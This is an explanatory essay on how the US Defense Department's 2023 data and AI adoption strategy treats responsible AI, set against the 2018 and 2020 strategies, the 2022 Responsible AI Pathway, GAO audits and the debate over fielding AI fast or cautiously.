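# Responsible AI in the US Defense Department's 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy

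## The department's commitments on responsible AI before November 2023

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, released its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* on 2 November 2023. The strategy is a plan to spread data tools and artificial intelligence (AI) through the whole department, and it replaced an AI strategy from 2018 and a data strategy from 2020. It includes a pyramid of priorities, the AI Hierarchy of Needs, with "Responsible AI" at the top. Responsible AI is the department's term for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five ethical principles it adopted in 2020.

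People disagree about the value of that placement. In the same document, the department committed to "prioritizing outcomes over processes" and proposed to manage the technical vulnerabilities that come with wider use of AI "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". A sympathetic reader could take this to mean that responsibility becomes part of everyday engineering, with users and testers catching faults early, while a sceptic could read it as permission to field systems first and check them afterwards. There is little outside commentary on the question, so most of the evidence comes from the official texts and later audits. To judge whether the 2023 strategy strengthened or weakened anything, readers also need to know what the department had already promised.

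### The strategies of 2018 and 2020

The department's first AI strategy is classified. The department released a public summary, Department of Defense (2018), on 12 February 2019, a day after a White House executive order on AI (Department of Defense, *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2019). The rationale for the strategy was that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, and that a department that failed to adopt it would be left with outdated systems and weaker alliances.

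The department's 2018 strategy called for a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and computing services so that units far from headquarters could experiment with AI on their own. The department expected the most transformative uses of AI to come from those units, not from central laboratories. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), established in June 2018, was responsible for building the foundation, running pilot projects and coordinating policy on ethics and safety. In 2023, the department described the 2018 strategy as a call for centralized infrastructure for AI development, which is accurate about the means but omits the purpose of helping units experiment.

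Craig Martell, who led the JAIC's successor in 2023, gave a practical reason for having built things centrally. He told reporters that in 2018 even industry had not worked out how to sell a complete machine-learning pipeline, the trade outlet Breaking Defense reported. By 2022 every major vendor offered one.

The 2018 strategy also has a chapter on "leading in military ethics and AI safety". The department promised to write principles for the use of AI in defense and to fund research into systems that are harder to hack, less prone to accidents and bias, and able to explain their outputs to users. It would also look for ways to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. It would share its ethical guidelines and safety procedures abroad and argue for a global set of guidelines on military AI. The chapter cited Directive 3000.09, from 2012, as an example of a rule already in force. That directive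 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Apart from the directive, little in the chapter required a program office to do anything specific before it fielded a system.

The 2018 text also emphasized speed. The department wanted to bring in AI "rapidly, iteratively, and responsibly", and it praised "rapid learning by failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". It had therefore paired quick cycles with responsible conduct about five years before that pairing drew attention in 2023.

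The Department of Defense's 2020 Data Strategy dealt with the data that AI systems learn from. Its seven goals, known as VAULTIS, are that data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. The strategy also added an ethical duty that begins before a model is trained. Staff were to weigh ethical concerns when they collect, share and use data, and to minimize sources of unintended bias. Unlike the 2018 ethics chapter, the strategy included a point at which a project could fail, because it made compliance with the department's data policies a "gate" for authorizations to operate, the approvals that a system needs before it can run.

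### The five AI Ethical Principles

In February 2020 the department adopted the ethical principles for AI that it had promised. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, had recommended them in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation with industry, academia, government and the public. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* gives competitive advantage in AI as one reason for adopting ethical principles, an early form of an argument the department later made central.

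The official wording is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. In plain words the principles are these:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and people remain answerable for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
- Traceable: the staff concerned understand the technology and how it was made, and the methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
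- Reliable: every system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: systems do their intended job, engineers design them to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and someone can switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses. Some are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can ask whether a system has a defined use, a test record and a way to shut it down. It is much more a matter of opinion whether someone showed "appropriate" care or took "deliberate steps" against bias, and the principles set no thresholds for either.

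The department's AI principles do have practical force, however. On the day the 2023 strategy came out, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that most commercial systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were not yet mature enough to comply with the principles, Breaking Defense reported. She said compliance was required for responsible operational use. On that reading, the principles could keep a popular technology out of operations.

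### The 2021 memorandum and its six tenets

Offices needed more than principles to guide their daily work, and Hicks addressed that need in a memorandum of 26 May 2021 (Department of Defense, 2021). She reaffirmed the five principles, which the previous administration had adopted, and applied them to all of the department's AI "of any scale", from business software to autonomous weapons. She then set out six "foundational tenets", the areas in which the department would put the principles into practice.

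The governance tenet called for oversight and accountability structures in the department and its components, which are the military services, combatant commands, defense agencies and other major parts of the department. The warfighter trust tenet called for training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. The AI product and acquisition lifecycle tenet called for tools, guidance and risk management from a system's design through its purchase and use. The requirements validation tenet would add responsible AI to the formal requirements for new systems, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves. The responsible AI ecosystem tenet covered work with allies, universities, industry and other agencies, and the workforce tenet covered recruiting and training people who understand responsible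 AI.

The requirements and acquisition tenets were where the principles could most directly affect what the department bought, because a large organization buys what its requirements documents specify. If responsible AI is in the requirement, a contractor has to deliver it and testers have something to test against. If it is missing, an ethics adviser who arrives later can only recommend it.

Hicks made the JAIC the coordinator and created a Responsible AI Working Council to draft a "Strategy & Implementation Pathway" with actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. The council's members, at the rank of colonel or the civilian equivalent, came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the testing office, the general counsel, the inspector general and about a dozen other offices. The council had 90 days to produce a first version. The final version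 was due within 150 days, in late October 2021, but appeared about eight months later.

### The new office and the 2022 audit

Part of the delay coincided with a reorganization. In December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office (the CDAO) would absorb the JAIC entirely and bring in the Defense Digital Service and the Chief Data Office, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021). She announced that the office had begun initial operations in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), dated 1 February, and set 1 June 2022 as the date for full operation.

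*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the department's 2018 AI strategy with ten characteristics that a comprehensive strategy should have. The strategy fully met four: a mission statement, goals, a commitment to ethical values and attention to the workforce. It partially met the other six, which included resources and risk. It discussed resources in general terms without identifying the people, technology or contracts needed to carry it out. It also listed risks from AI but did not describe how the department would mitigate or respond to them.

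The auditors had read both the classified strategy and its public summary, so secrecy does not explain the gaps. GAO gave the strategy a full mark for ethics because it included leadership in military ethics and AI safety as a strategic area. The mark measures stated commitment, not practice, so it deserves less weight than it might seem to. The strategy received it despite having no plan for what to do when a system went wrong.

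A JAIC official told the auditors that nobody had determined the resources when the strategy came out. The Navy's own AI plans omitted risk altogether, and when asked about them, a Navy official said the service had too few AI systems in the field to have the data it needed to determine risk. Some risks do show up only in use, but waiting for that data means analyzing risk after systems are fielded, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of safety.

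The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. GAO later closed the one on comprehensive strategies, citing the 2023 strategy's coverage of data, governance, performance and monitoring. GAO did not mention a costed budget in its stated reasons. As of August 2026, it had not closed the recommendation that the department define who is responsible for what when its organizations collaborate on AI.

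### How the 2022 Pathway worked

Hicks signed the finished plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), in June 2022, and the new office publicized it in CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). The Pathway set a goal for each of the six tenets from 2021 and divided the goals into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort". It assigned each task to a named organization or office so that Congress or an auditor would know whom to ask if the task stalled.

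GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, explains that the lines of effort were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources needed to apply the ethical principles at every stage of a system's life. For example, the governance tenet calls for oversight within each component as well as at the top of the department. To provide that oversight, one line of effort had components designate or hire a lead for responsible AI. According to CDAO officials, it was among the first that the department completed. It had to come early because the leads were there to support work on the other lines. Tasks that involved guidance, policy or training for the whole department fell more naturally to the CDAO, which had the central role.

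This division of labor put a burden on the components. The CDAO wrote the guidance, but they carried out much of the work and, under the Pathway, also had to find their own money, staff and expertise for it. Three months before the Pathway, GAO had faulted the 2018 strategy for failing to identify the resources it needed. The Pathway was better at specifying who would act, but it largely left the services and agencies to work out the resources, and they had other priorities to fund.

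The department argued that taking on 64 tasks would help it adopt AI faster. According to GAO's summary of the Pathway, responsible AI fosters trust and accuracy, which overcome uncertainty and hesitancy. On this reasoning, a commander will not rely on a tool that might fail unpredictably, but testing, documentation and a working off switch give that commander enough confidence to use it.

The argument is strongest when users' doubts are the main obstacle to adopting a system. It is weaker when commanders already want a tool and the test office needs another six months, because the safeguard then delays adoption and someone has to choose between them. The argument also assumes that users' trust depends on evidence. Users can trust a system too much, and an office that measured its success by how quickly people adopted AI would have no reason to notice.

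## What the 2023 strategy says about responsible AI

The CDAO wrote the 26-page strategy under its chief, Craig Martell, a machine-learning specialist from the technology industry. The strategy doesn't list AI systems to build. Martell told reporters at the launch that it was "not a capability development strategy", Federal News Network reported, because what wins today might not win tomorrow. He wanted to improve the organization in which people adopt these tools. Most of the material on responsible AI is therefore about how people should work rather than about particular systems.

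### What it replaced and what it left in force

The 2023 strategy replaced those of 2018 and 2020 but kept much of the 2020 data strategy. An appendix includes the earlier VAULTIS goals, and the Department of Defense told components that their plans based on the 2020 document were "still sound".

The department left the 2022 Pathway in force, and the 2023 strategy cites it in two places. Footnote 3, attached to the definition of Responsible AI, refers readers to the Pathway for more information. A passage on risk management states that component leaders and technologists "remain committed" to the Pathway's objectives and to developing AI in line with the five ethical principles. Neither passage repeats any of the Pathway's 64 tasks or connects them to the new goals, so someone who read only the 2023 strategy would learn that a plan for responsible AI existed but not what it required. Another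 footnote lists seven earlier documents as part of the department's strategic foundation, including its plans for software and network security, but not the Pathway. The department did not call that list complete, so the omission may mean little.

Hicks said at the launch that the strategy took account of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, according to Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption*. But the text never mentions generative AI or language models. Security reviewers had cleared it for publication on 27 June 2023, and the department did not set up Task Force Lima, its group for studying generative AI, until August. Hicks was applying the ethical principles herself when she warned that most commercial language-model systems fell short of them, since the strategy contains no such judgment.

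### The AI Hierarchy of Needs

The hierarchy is a three-layer pyramid with quality data at the bottom, because analytics and AI both depend on it. The appendix gives data owners seven dimensions of quality to assess, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, with questions for each. These include how they measure error, whether the error is tolerable for the purpose, and whether anyone could tamper with the data or "poison" it (corrupt it to mislead the systems that use it).

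The middle layer is "insightful analytics and metrics", the models and charts that leaders need to understand their area and what drives results in it. Responsible AI is the top layer. The strategy's definition adds an aim to the ethical principles: "delivering better, faster insights and improved mission outcomes" while following them.

Data governance supports the lower two layers. It includes deciding who owns a dataset, who may see it and who has to fix it. Assurance, which means testing, evaluation, validation and verification, supports the top layer. "Enablers" such as hiring and training people with digital skills surround the pyramid.

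Nextgov described five "progressive tiers" instead of three layers, and the department's launch article, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*, lists the same five items in the same order: quality data, governance, analytics, assurance and responsible AI. The difference matters most for assurance. Calling it a tier makes it look like a stage that a project completes on the way to responsible AI, whereas a supporting process can continue for as long as the system is in use, which fits the principle that the department should test its AI throughout its life.

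The top layer's label, responsible AI, was new. In March 2023, Martell's (2023) *Statement for the Record* presented a "Digital Hierarchy of Needs" to a House subcommittee. Its AI area was called "AI/ML services" (ML is machine learning), and the accompanying text had one paragraph on responsible AI. In an interview later that year, SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, he described the pyramid as having simply "AI at the top". The department thus relabeled the AI layer as responsible AI and did not add a layer of ethics above it.

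The placement is therefore a fairly strong statement of policy, since the pyramid has no category for AI that is not responsible. Whether it changed anything in practice depends on who checks, because a program office can call any project responsible. The definition also mixes conduct with performance, so an office could cite faster insights as evidence of responsible AI even if its system violated the principles.

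Martell's deputy, Margie Palmieri, told Bloomberg Government that responsibility is linked to AI in particular because AI is "a learning system", whereas military hardware changes little in the field unless someone modifies it. People have to retrain AI carefully to keep it accurate and secure.

Putting responsibility at the top of the pyramid also raises the worry that the department will get to it last. The department's data problems are vast, and if it had to solve them first, it might never get to responsibility. MeriTalk reported Martell's reply that the order was logical, not chronological. "If you do not have high-quality data, AI is a fool's errand," he said. Work on all the layers would proceed at the same time, according to McKay in *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

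This is a good answer to the worry about delay, but it leaves another problem. Each layer of the pyramid depends only on the layers below it, so AI needs good data, but nothing in the diagram makes data collection depend on responsible conduct. If the department gathers personal information that it should not have, the harm occurs at the bottom layer, before anyone trains a model. The department partly addressed this elsewhere in the strategy by calling for "responsible collection, storage, and management" of data and attention to industry practice on data ethics.

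### How speed was supposed to make AI more responsible

The strategy's central argument is that agile adoption, meaning early release followed by quick improvements, produces more responsible AI. It has four steps:

1. A team puts a basic version, or "minimum viable product", into an operational setting early. The department wanted to measure deployment speed "in hours or days, not months or years".
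2. Users, subject matter experts and test experts tell the developers what works and what fails.
3. The developers fix the problems and release the next version. Each cycle reduces risk a little, so the department does not have to stake everything on one large release.
4. After enough cycles, the systems become "more stable, secure, ethical, and trustworthy".

These steps explain the department's lines on "prioritizing outcomes over processes" and on managing risk by continuous deployment, "not by flawless forecasting."

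Those lines are less permissive than they sound out of context. Just before the line on forecasting, the department wrote that new technical vulnerabilities "require rigorous protection measures". Three pages later, it promised a path to wide-scale adoption only to capabilities that succeed "after rigorous testing". But the strategy sets no equally clear condition for a first release, so a team would have to check other policies to learn how much testing must come first.

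There is a good technical case for continuing to test after release, because even a thorough test before fielding would not catch a problem that appears a year later. Martell said in *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, that a model stops working well when the world no longer resembles the past it learned from. Something as simple as a cratered road can cause this. He complained that the department tends to "ship and forget" its models.

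The CDAO also wanted its staff to worry about the harm that delay could do. It commissioned Singer and Cole (2023), a fictional GAO report dated August 2028 and published in *Defense Data*. The imaginary auditors link a US defeat in the Pacific to failures in the department's data systems, and fault a culture in which staff feel pressure to deliver a "100%" solution and fear for their careers if something unconventional fails. The story is not evidence about real programs, but it shows what the office wanted people to take from the strategy. Even the fictional auditors conclude that "many, but not all" programs would benefit from early release. The strategy contains no such exception, and the closest it comes is a promise that governance will be "risk-adjusted".

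The argument works only if failures are visible, reversible and minor enough to learn from. Commercial software often meets these conditions. When a button breaks, customers complain and engineers restore the previous version. Military AI sometimes meets them too. *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2024) describes Smart Sensor, software that detects objects from an MQ-9 Reaper drone. In fiscal year 2023, the team deployed it to the Indo-Pacific for a limited assessment and retrained it there for maritime missions instead of land ones. Some objectives needed more work afterwards, and Martell valued the deployment for its lessons. Missing a ship in a trial like this is acceptable because it shows the team a flaw in the software.

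Failures are harder to see when they affect people outside the feedback loop. The department's loop includes developers, users and experts, but not, for example, a civilian whom a surveillance tool wrongly flags, and the tool's users may never learn of the error. Hicks argued at the launch that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", which would mean that anyone who wants a working system also wants a safe one. That is true of a drone that crashes, but less convincing for a system that serves its operators well while invading someone's privacy.

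Early feedback can also teach only so much because, as Martell pointed out, the world changes. A tool may go through dozens of successful cycles in peacetime and then meet an enemy trying to deceive it. In his 2024 testimony, Martell acknowledged an "inherent tension" between preparing to "fight tonight" and trying to "get it done right". The 2023 strategy mostly presents speed and responsibility as supporting each other, so it gives program managers little help when they have to choose between them.

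### The dashboard example

The department gave one example of the approach. A user asks for an advanced decision support model with "recurring excursion capability", meaning it can run an analysis repeatedly under different assumptions. In the near term, the user could field a simpler analytics dashboard to understand the current situation and work out better questions.

Martell said in 2022 that most people who ask for AI want "a really good dashboard that just tells them where their stuff is", according to Defense News' *Pentagon's AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO's Martell says*. By 2024 he was telling audiences that good data and a dashboard could satisfy 80% of the demand for AI, though that figure sounds more like a guess based on experience than a measurement.

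The strategy does not give details of the user's problem, so suppose that a logistics officer wants a model to recommend where to store spare parts. Each layer of the pyramid would require something different:

- Quality data: depots report their stock in a common format and often enough to be useful, and a named person corrects the records.
- Analytics and metrics: a dashboard shows the stock at each site and the date of the last report. The officer may discover that one depot reports two weeks late, or that the real shortage is of trucks, in which case the model would have answered the wrong question.
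- Responsible AI: the model has a defined use, documented data sources and an off switch. Testers compare its recommendations with past demand before the officer relies on it, and they keep checking afterwards.

Mistakes at the dashboard stage do little harm. If a part is not on the shelf, someone notices, and the result is a phone call or a wasted delivery. The example therefore favors the agile argument. It also supports a more cautious idea than that argument, because the user starts with a simple tool rather than fielding an unfinished version of the advanced model.

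A contrasting example, not taken from the strategy, is software that ranks buildings by how likely they are to house enemy fighters. If planners use an early version to choose targets for air strikes and trust it when it ranks an apartment block too high, people die, and no later release can undo that. The error may also go unnoticed, because the aircrew sees that it hit the intended building but may never learn who was inside. An investigation could take months, while new versions come out every few days.

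When a tool's errors would be irreversible, developers could still improve it in quick cycles by testing it on past cases or in exercises where nobody acts on its output. The department's plans for continuous experiments and multinational exercises allowed such testing, but the strategy did not require teams to test these tools this way for longer. It recommended agile development for all five of its desired outcomes, which range from efficient business operations to "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it).

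Some protection comes from outside the strategy. In January 2023, the department updated Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, though the directive does not apply to cyber operations, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden executive order* (2023). Hicks also said at the launch that humans would stay responsible for the use of deadly force. In the targeting illustration, a human does make the final decision, but that person could still rely on a bad ranking, which a promise of human responsibility does not improve.

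### Responsible AI among the six goals

None of the strategy's six goals is solely about responsible AI. It appears in all of them in some form:

| Goal | What it includes on responsible AI |
|---|---|
| Improve data management | Responsible collection and storage; attention to data ethics |
| Deliver capabilities | Testing alongside users; rigorous testing before wide-scale adoption |
| Strengthen governance and remove policy barriers | Responsible AI as a governance priority; privacy and civil liberties |
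| Invest in infrastructure | Shared services for responsible AI |
| Advance the AI ecosystem | Democratic norms in work with partners; verification and validation of commercial models |
| Expand digital talent | Training for nontechnical staff who will oversee responsible use |

The strategy's governance goal, which deals most with oversight, also includes removing policy barriers. Its aim is to ensure "responsible behavior, processes, and outcomes while accelerating the pace of adoption". Responsible AI is one of six department-wide governance priorities, along with areas such as cybersecurity and records management. The supporting policies are to be "minimally prescriptive".

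Light rules can make sense in an organization this large, because a payroll office and a submarine fleet need different procedures and a detailed central rule could suit neither. The department targeted barriers that "unnecessarily" inhibit work such as research and information sharing, but it gave no test for deciding which barriers are unnecessary. For example, a second review of a model's training data may seem like needless delay to the team that built the model but basic care to the people it affects.

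In Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023), Martell said components could choose their own commercial tools for building AI as long as they followed common patterns for monitoring and evaluating models and for labeling data. This condition was meaningful because monitoring and evaluation are central to responsible AI. However, McKay reported that the coming guidance would recommend practices rather than set strict requirements.

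The infrastructure goal is more centralized. The department generally let components keep their own systems where they had special needs, but it made an exception for AI because few people have the expertise to customize "safe and reliable" systems. Components were to centralize some AI development platforms and make the most of "responsible AI shared services". The strategy does not list these services, but they likely include the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which Martell described in 2023 testimony. The CDAO was building this set of tools to test how well models resist attack and whether people can understand and trust their outputs. Sharing such tools could help a small agency more than another statement of principle, since the agency may have nobody who could build them.

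Privacy and civil liberties appear under governance and again under risk management, where the department promised "transparent governance and compliance processes" to address the full scope of the risks. The department did not say who would create these processes or when.

### What components had to do

The implementation section sets one firm deadline. Each component had 60 days from publication, until 1 January 2024, to designate a team or office responsible for carrying out the strategy. This duty covered the strategy as a whole, and a component could meet it without giving anyone new authority over responsible AI.

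Components would then tailor their work to their missions, the law and their "self-assessed data maturity levels". Self-assessment makes some sense, because a component knows its own records better than the CDAO does, but it also lets the component grade itself. The department did not ask for a similar assessment of how well a component could test or oversee AI.

The CDAO and a council of senior officials were to work with components on performance indicators tied to the strategy's outcomes and goals. The CDAO would review the strategy every year and report the results through the same council. The strategy contains no indicator or deadline specific to responsible AI and does not require publication of the annual review.

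Much therefore depended on the implementation guidance, which officials expected to release within a few months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). The DoD Office of Inspector General later found that the CDAO was overdue in developing an implementation plan and an AI policy. The delays left the rest of the department unsure of the CDAO's responsibilities, and the lack of policy caused confusion between the CDAO and the office of the chief information officer.

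## The case that it strengthened the 2022 plan and the case that it weakened it

Few commentators on the 2023 strategy asked how it affected the Pathway. Defense One's *DOD's new AI and data strategy gives industry a challenge* (2023) presented it as a plan for sharing data, and reported Martell's view that the biggest challenge would be getting technology companies to work together. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DoD Releases Additional Guidance on the Department's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023), told its clients to look out for contracts. Those who discussed responsibility mostly argued about whether the military was moving too fast or too slowly. The unattributed arguments below rest only on a comparison of the texts.

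### Too fast or too slow

Klare (2023) made the most direct criticism a month after the launch, in *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI*, an article in the magazine *Arms Control Today*. He wrote that the department claimed to balance speed and safety but that "the overwhelming emphasis is on speed". He attributed this to what looked like an arms-racing mindset, and quoted the strategy's passages on China's plans to field military AI. Weissman and Wooten (2024), in *A.I. Joe*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, also saw acceleration as the core message. They described the ethical principles and the Pathway as well, and their main worry was autonomous weapons, which the strategy does not regulate.

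Klare also objected to decentralization, which now let commands and agencies choose their own AI products. He wrote that some senior officials acknowledged this would make it harder to ensure that the products met the department's standards. As evidence, he quoted Hicks's warning about commercial language models. But the warning was about the state of the products, not about who buys them, so it doesn't support his point very well.

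Under the strategy's "adopt-buy-create" rule, officials first look for a tool the department already has, then for one on the open market, and build their own only if neither will do. The department was therefore steering its buyers toward commercial products in the same week that Hicks said many of the newest ones fell short of its ethical principles. According to Klare, she insisted that testing and oversight could make these tools compliant over time. Breaking Defense reported that the department had found more than 180 uses where generative AI could add value "with oversight", such as debugging software and speeding up the analysis of battle damage.

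How worrying this is depends on whether the department would hold a product back until it complied. Martell, at least, talked as if it would. Weissman and Wooten cite an August 2023 television interview in which he said that a chatbot advising troops on a new battlefield technology had better be right 99.999% of the time.

Klare was mistaken when he wrote that Task Force Lima, a team of some 400 specialists, had overall responsibility for compliance with the department's safety and ethical standards. Hicks had set it up to deal with generative AI, so a component that bought an image classifier, for example, would have had to look elsewhere for guidance.

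Many former officials had the opposite complaint. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, published *AI Is Already at War* (2023) nine days before the strategy came out. She wrote that the Pentagon needed to "accelerate—not slow—its adoption of responsible AI" or risk losing its military superiority to China. She disclosed that she had advised two companies that sell military AI, Shield AI and Rhombus Power. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, had complained in 2021 that the department had neither a strategy to win the AI competition nor the resources to carry one out, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

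Flournoy partly agrees with Klare, though. She thought that putting the department's responsible AI rules into practice was "still in its infancy", and that Congress had not given the CDAO the resources to drive the work. She also wanted stricter rules, under which vendors would have to disclose where their training data came from, and users and developers should be able to explain how a model behaves. One practical reason was that if an AI system caused a disaster on the battlefield before the public trusted the military's use of AI, troops would stop relying on the technology and lawmakers might suspend it. So a reader who accepts her case for speed still has grounds to ask whether the strategy did enough for safeguards.

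The department held that it could not choose between faster adoption and responsible use. "It has to be both," Hicks told a conference in October 2024, according to *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use* (Olay, 2024). Radha Plumb, who succeeded Martell at the CDAO, and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz later went further. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), they called the supposed conflict between the two a "false dichotomy". They cited the department's effort to connect its command centers, in which technologists worked directly with troops and reached a minimum usable version in 18 months. The example is good evidence that the agile method delivers quickly, but it is harder to tell from it whether the method delivers responsibly. Plumb had also run the office that led the work.

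The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in 2026 that the Biden administration's rules for managing the risks of military AI were "inadequate to begin with". This criticism covers much more than the 2023 strategy.

### What the strategy added to the Pathway

The best argument that the strategy strengthened the Pathway is that it gave people who would never have opened the Pathway a reason to know it existed. In 2022 responsible AI had its own plan, which a data manager or a budget officer could ignore as somebody else's job. In 2023 the department made responsible AI the stated aim of all its work on data and analytics.

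The department had only relabeled the top of its pyramid, as a skeptic could point out, but labels can matter in a bureaucracy. An official who wants money for a test team can cite the label to argue that the team serves the department's declared goal. The argument would be more convincing if the strategy had also given that official a budget line or a deadline to cite.

The department also called sound assurance processes "imperative for Responsible AI", which ties an ethical aim to something an engineer can do. Without a test record, a program office would have trouble arguing that its system met the strategy's definition. But like the rest of the document, this passage sets no minimum test and no consequence for skipping one.

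The emphasis on data is a more concrete gain. The Department of Defense wrote that better data governance and quality could mitigate "certain risks", including the spread of unintended bias across the organization. If several agencies train models on the same maintenance records, and bases in hot climates underreport breakdowns, every model will underestimate how often equipment fails in the heat. If the owner of the records fixes the reporting, all the models can improve once their developers retrain them, whereas an ethics review of one model would help only that model.

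But accurate data can still lead to unfair results. If past promotion boards favored officers from certain career fields, a model trained on a complete and error-free record of their decisions will do the same. Someone has to judge whether those decisions are worth copying, and none of the seven dimensions of data quality in the strategy's appendix covers that. The department was appropriately modest in referring to "certain risks".

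### What it left out or moved down

The strategy added no tasks, money or deadlines for responsible AI. As far as the formal status of the 2022 plan goes, it didn't need to, because the Pathway was still in force and nothing in the 2023 text cancelled or softened any of its 64 lines of effort. Copying them into the strategy would have made it longer but no stricter.

This argument is less convincing as an account of how offices set priorities. Components had to fund much of the Pathway themselves, and the 2023 strategy gave them a second plan to carry out, with newer instructions and the deputy secretary's attention. The department promised to measure progress on the second plan against its key outcomes and strategic goals. All five outcomes concern military or business performance, from battlefield awareness to efficient administration. The governance goal mentions responsible behavior,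 so the CDAO and the components could have devised a measure for it, but they were not required to. A component short of staff would probably work first on whatever its superiors were measuring.

Decentralization, with components rating their own data maturity, raises a similar difficulty. Martell defended it by saying that the services had "wildly different needs" and started from wildly different places, Federal News Network reported, though he still insisted on common patterns of sharing and access. The Pathway also relied on the components, so the weakness predates the 2023 strategy. But the strategy promoted local choice as an advantage, and the more tools the components choose for themselves, the more systems need to be checked.

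The two documents differ most in their reasoning about speed, although the department valued it in both. Weissman and Wooten quote a Pathway passage about considering risks from the start of a project while still developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". In 2022, the department argued that responsible practices would speed up adoption, because people adopt systems they trust. In 2023, it argued that frequent releases would make AI more responsible by exposing faults. A manager with three weeks left and an unfinished safety test could take the 2022 argument as a reason to finish the test, so that users will trust the system, and the 2023 argument as a reason to release the system and learn from what happens.

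Both can be true of the same project. Testers are part of the 2023 feedback loop, and a team that releases often may well earn trust by fixing problems promptly. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, saw little difference in purpose between the documents. In a passage on the industrial base rather than ethics, he described the department's data, responsible AI and adoption strategies as largely focused on adoption. If he is right, the Pathway never put safety above adoption, so the 2023 strategy didn't displace a plan that did.

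The 2018 strategy had a chapter on leading in ethics and safety, and the 2023 strategy lists international leadership in "military ethics and AI safety" among its predecessor's main emphases. None of the 2023 strategy's six goals keeps that emphasis under the same name. The nearest equivalent is a promise to "promote democratic norms and values" with partners, which is much vaguer.

Work on responsible AI continued, however. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and almost 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Olay. Such diplomacy doesn't depend on whether an adoption strategy has a chapter on responsible AI. The 2023 strategy did demote responsible AI on paper, but that is weak evidence that the department had lost interest in it.

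### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The first substantial product to appear after the launch came from the Pathway. On 14 November 2023, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) announced a public website that guides project teams through the ethical principles. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO had already given department employees a document version that September, before the strategy came out. The toolkit therefore shows that work on the Pathway was continuing, but the strategy deserves little credit for it.

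The toolkit has two main parts, a long set of assessment questions and a list of more than 70 tools for reducing risks. The questions follow six steps, whose initials spell SHIELD. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* uses software that detects and tracks objects as an example. A team building such software to spot boats might go through the steps like this (the boats and the weather are invented for illustration):

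1. Set foundations. The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, and the harms that could follow. It writes short "statements of concern", such as "the software may mistake fishing boats for patrol boats in heavy rain".
2. Hone operationalizations. It turns each concern into something measurable, here the rate of false identifications in rain.
3. Improve and innovate. It picks tools that could reduce the problem. Some estimate how uncertain the model is about an answer, and others detect images unlike those it learned from, so that the software can leave doubtful cases to a person.
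4. Evaluate progress. It tests whether the error rate has fallen far enough.
5. Log for traceability. It checks that its documentation is complete and passes on what it has learned.
6. Detect via continuous monitoring. It watches for declining performance once the software is in use.

The statements of concern should stay on the list for the whole project. Each item shows who should be responsible, who is accountable, and whom to consult or inform. A program manager doesn't have to be an expert on everything, and each team member can filter the list to see only the items relevant to them.

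The toolkit labels some questions "gates", meaning that a team should settle them before it moves to the next stage. A shortened version consists almost entirely of these questions. But the team often has to decide for itself what counts as passing, for instance how many misidentified fishing boats are too many. This makes sense because the team knows its mission better than a central office does, but it also allows a team in a hurry to set itself an easy test. The CDAO planned to add a tool to clarify who was accountable for setting and passing the gates, but the first version did not include it.

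More importantly, the department described the toolkit as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own. Projects had more reason to use it where another rule applied. Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons projects to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway, and a completed assessment could help them show this. For software that recommends spare parts or sorts job applications, the main incentive was that good records make legal and security reviews easier.

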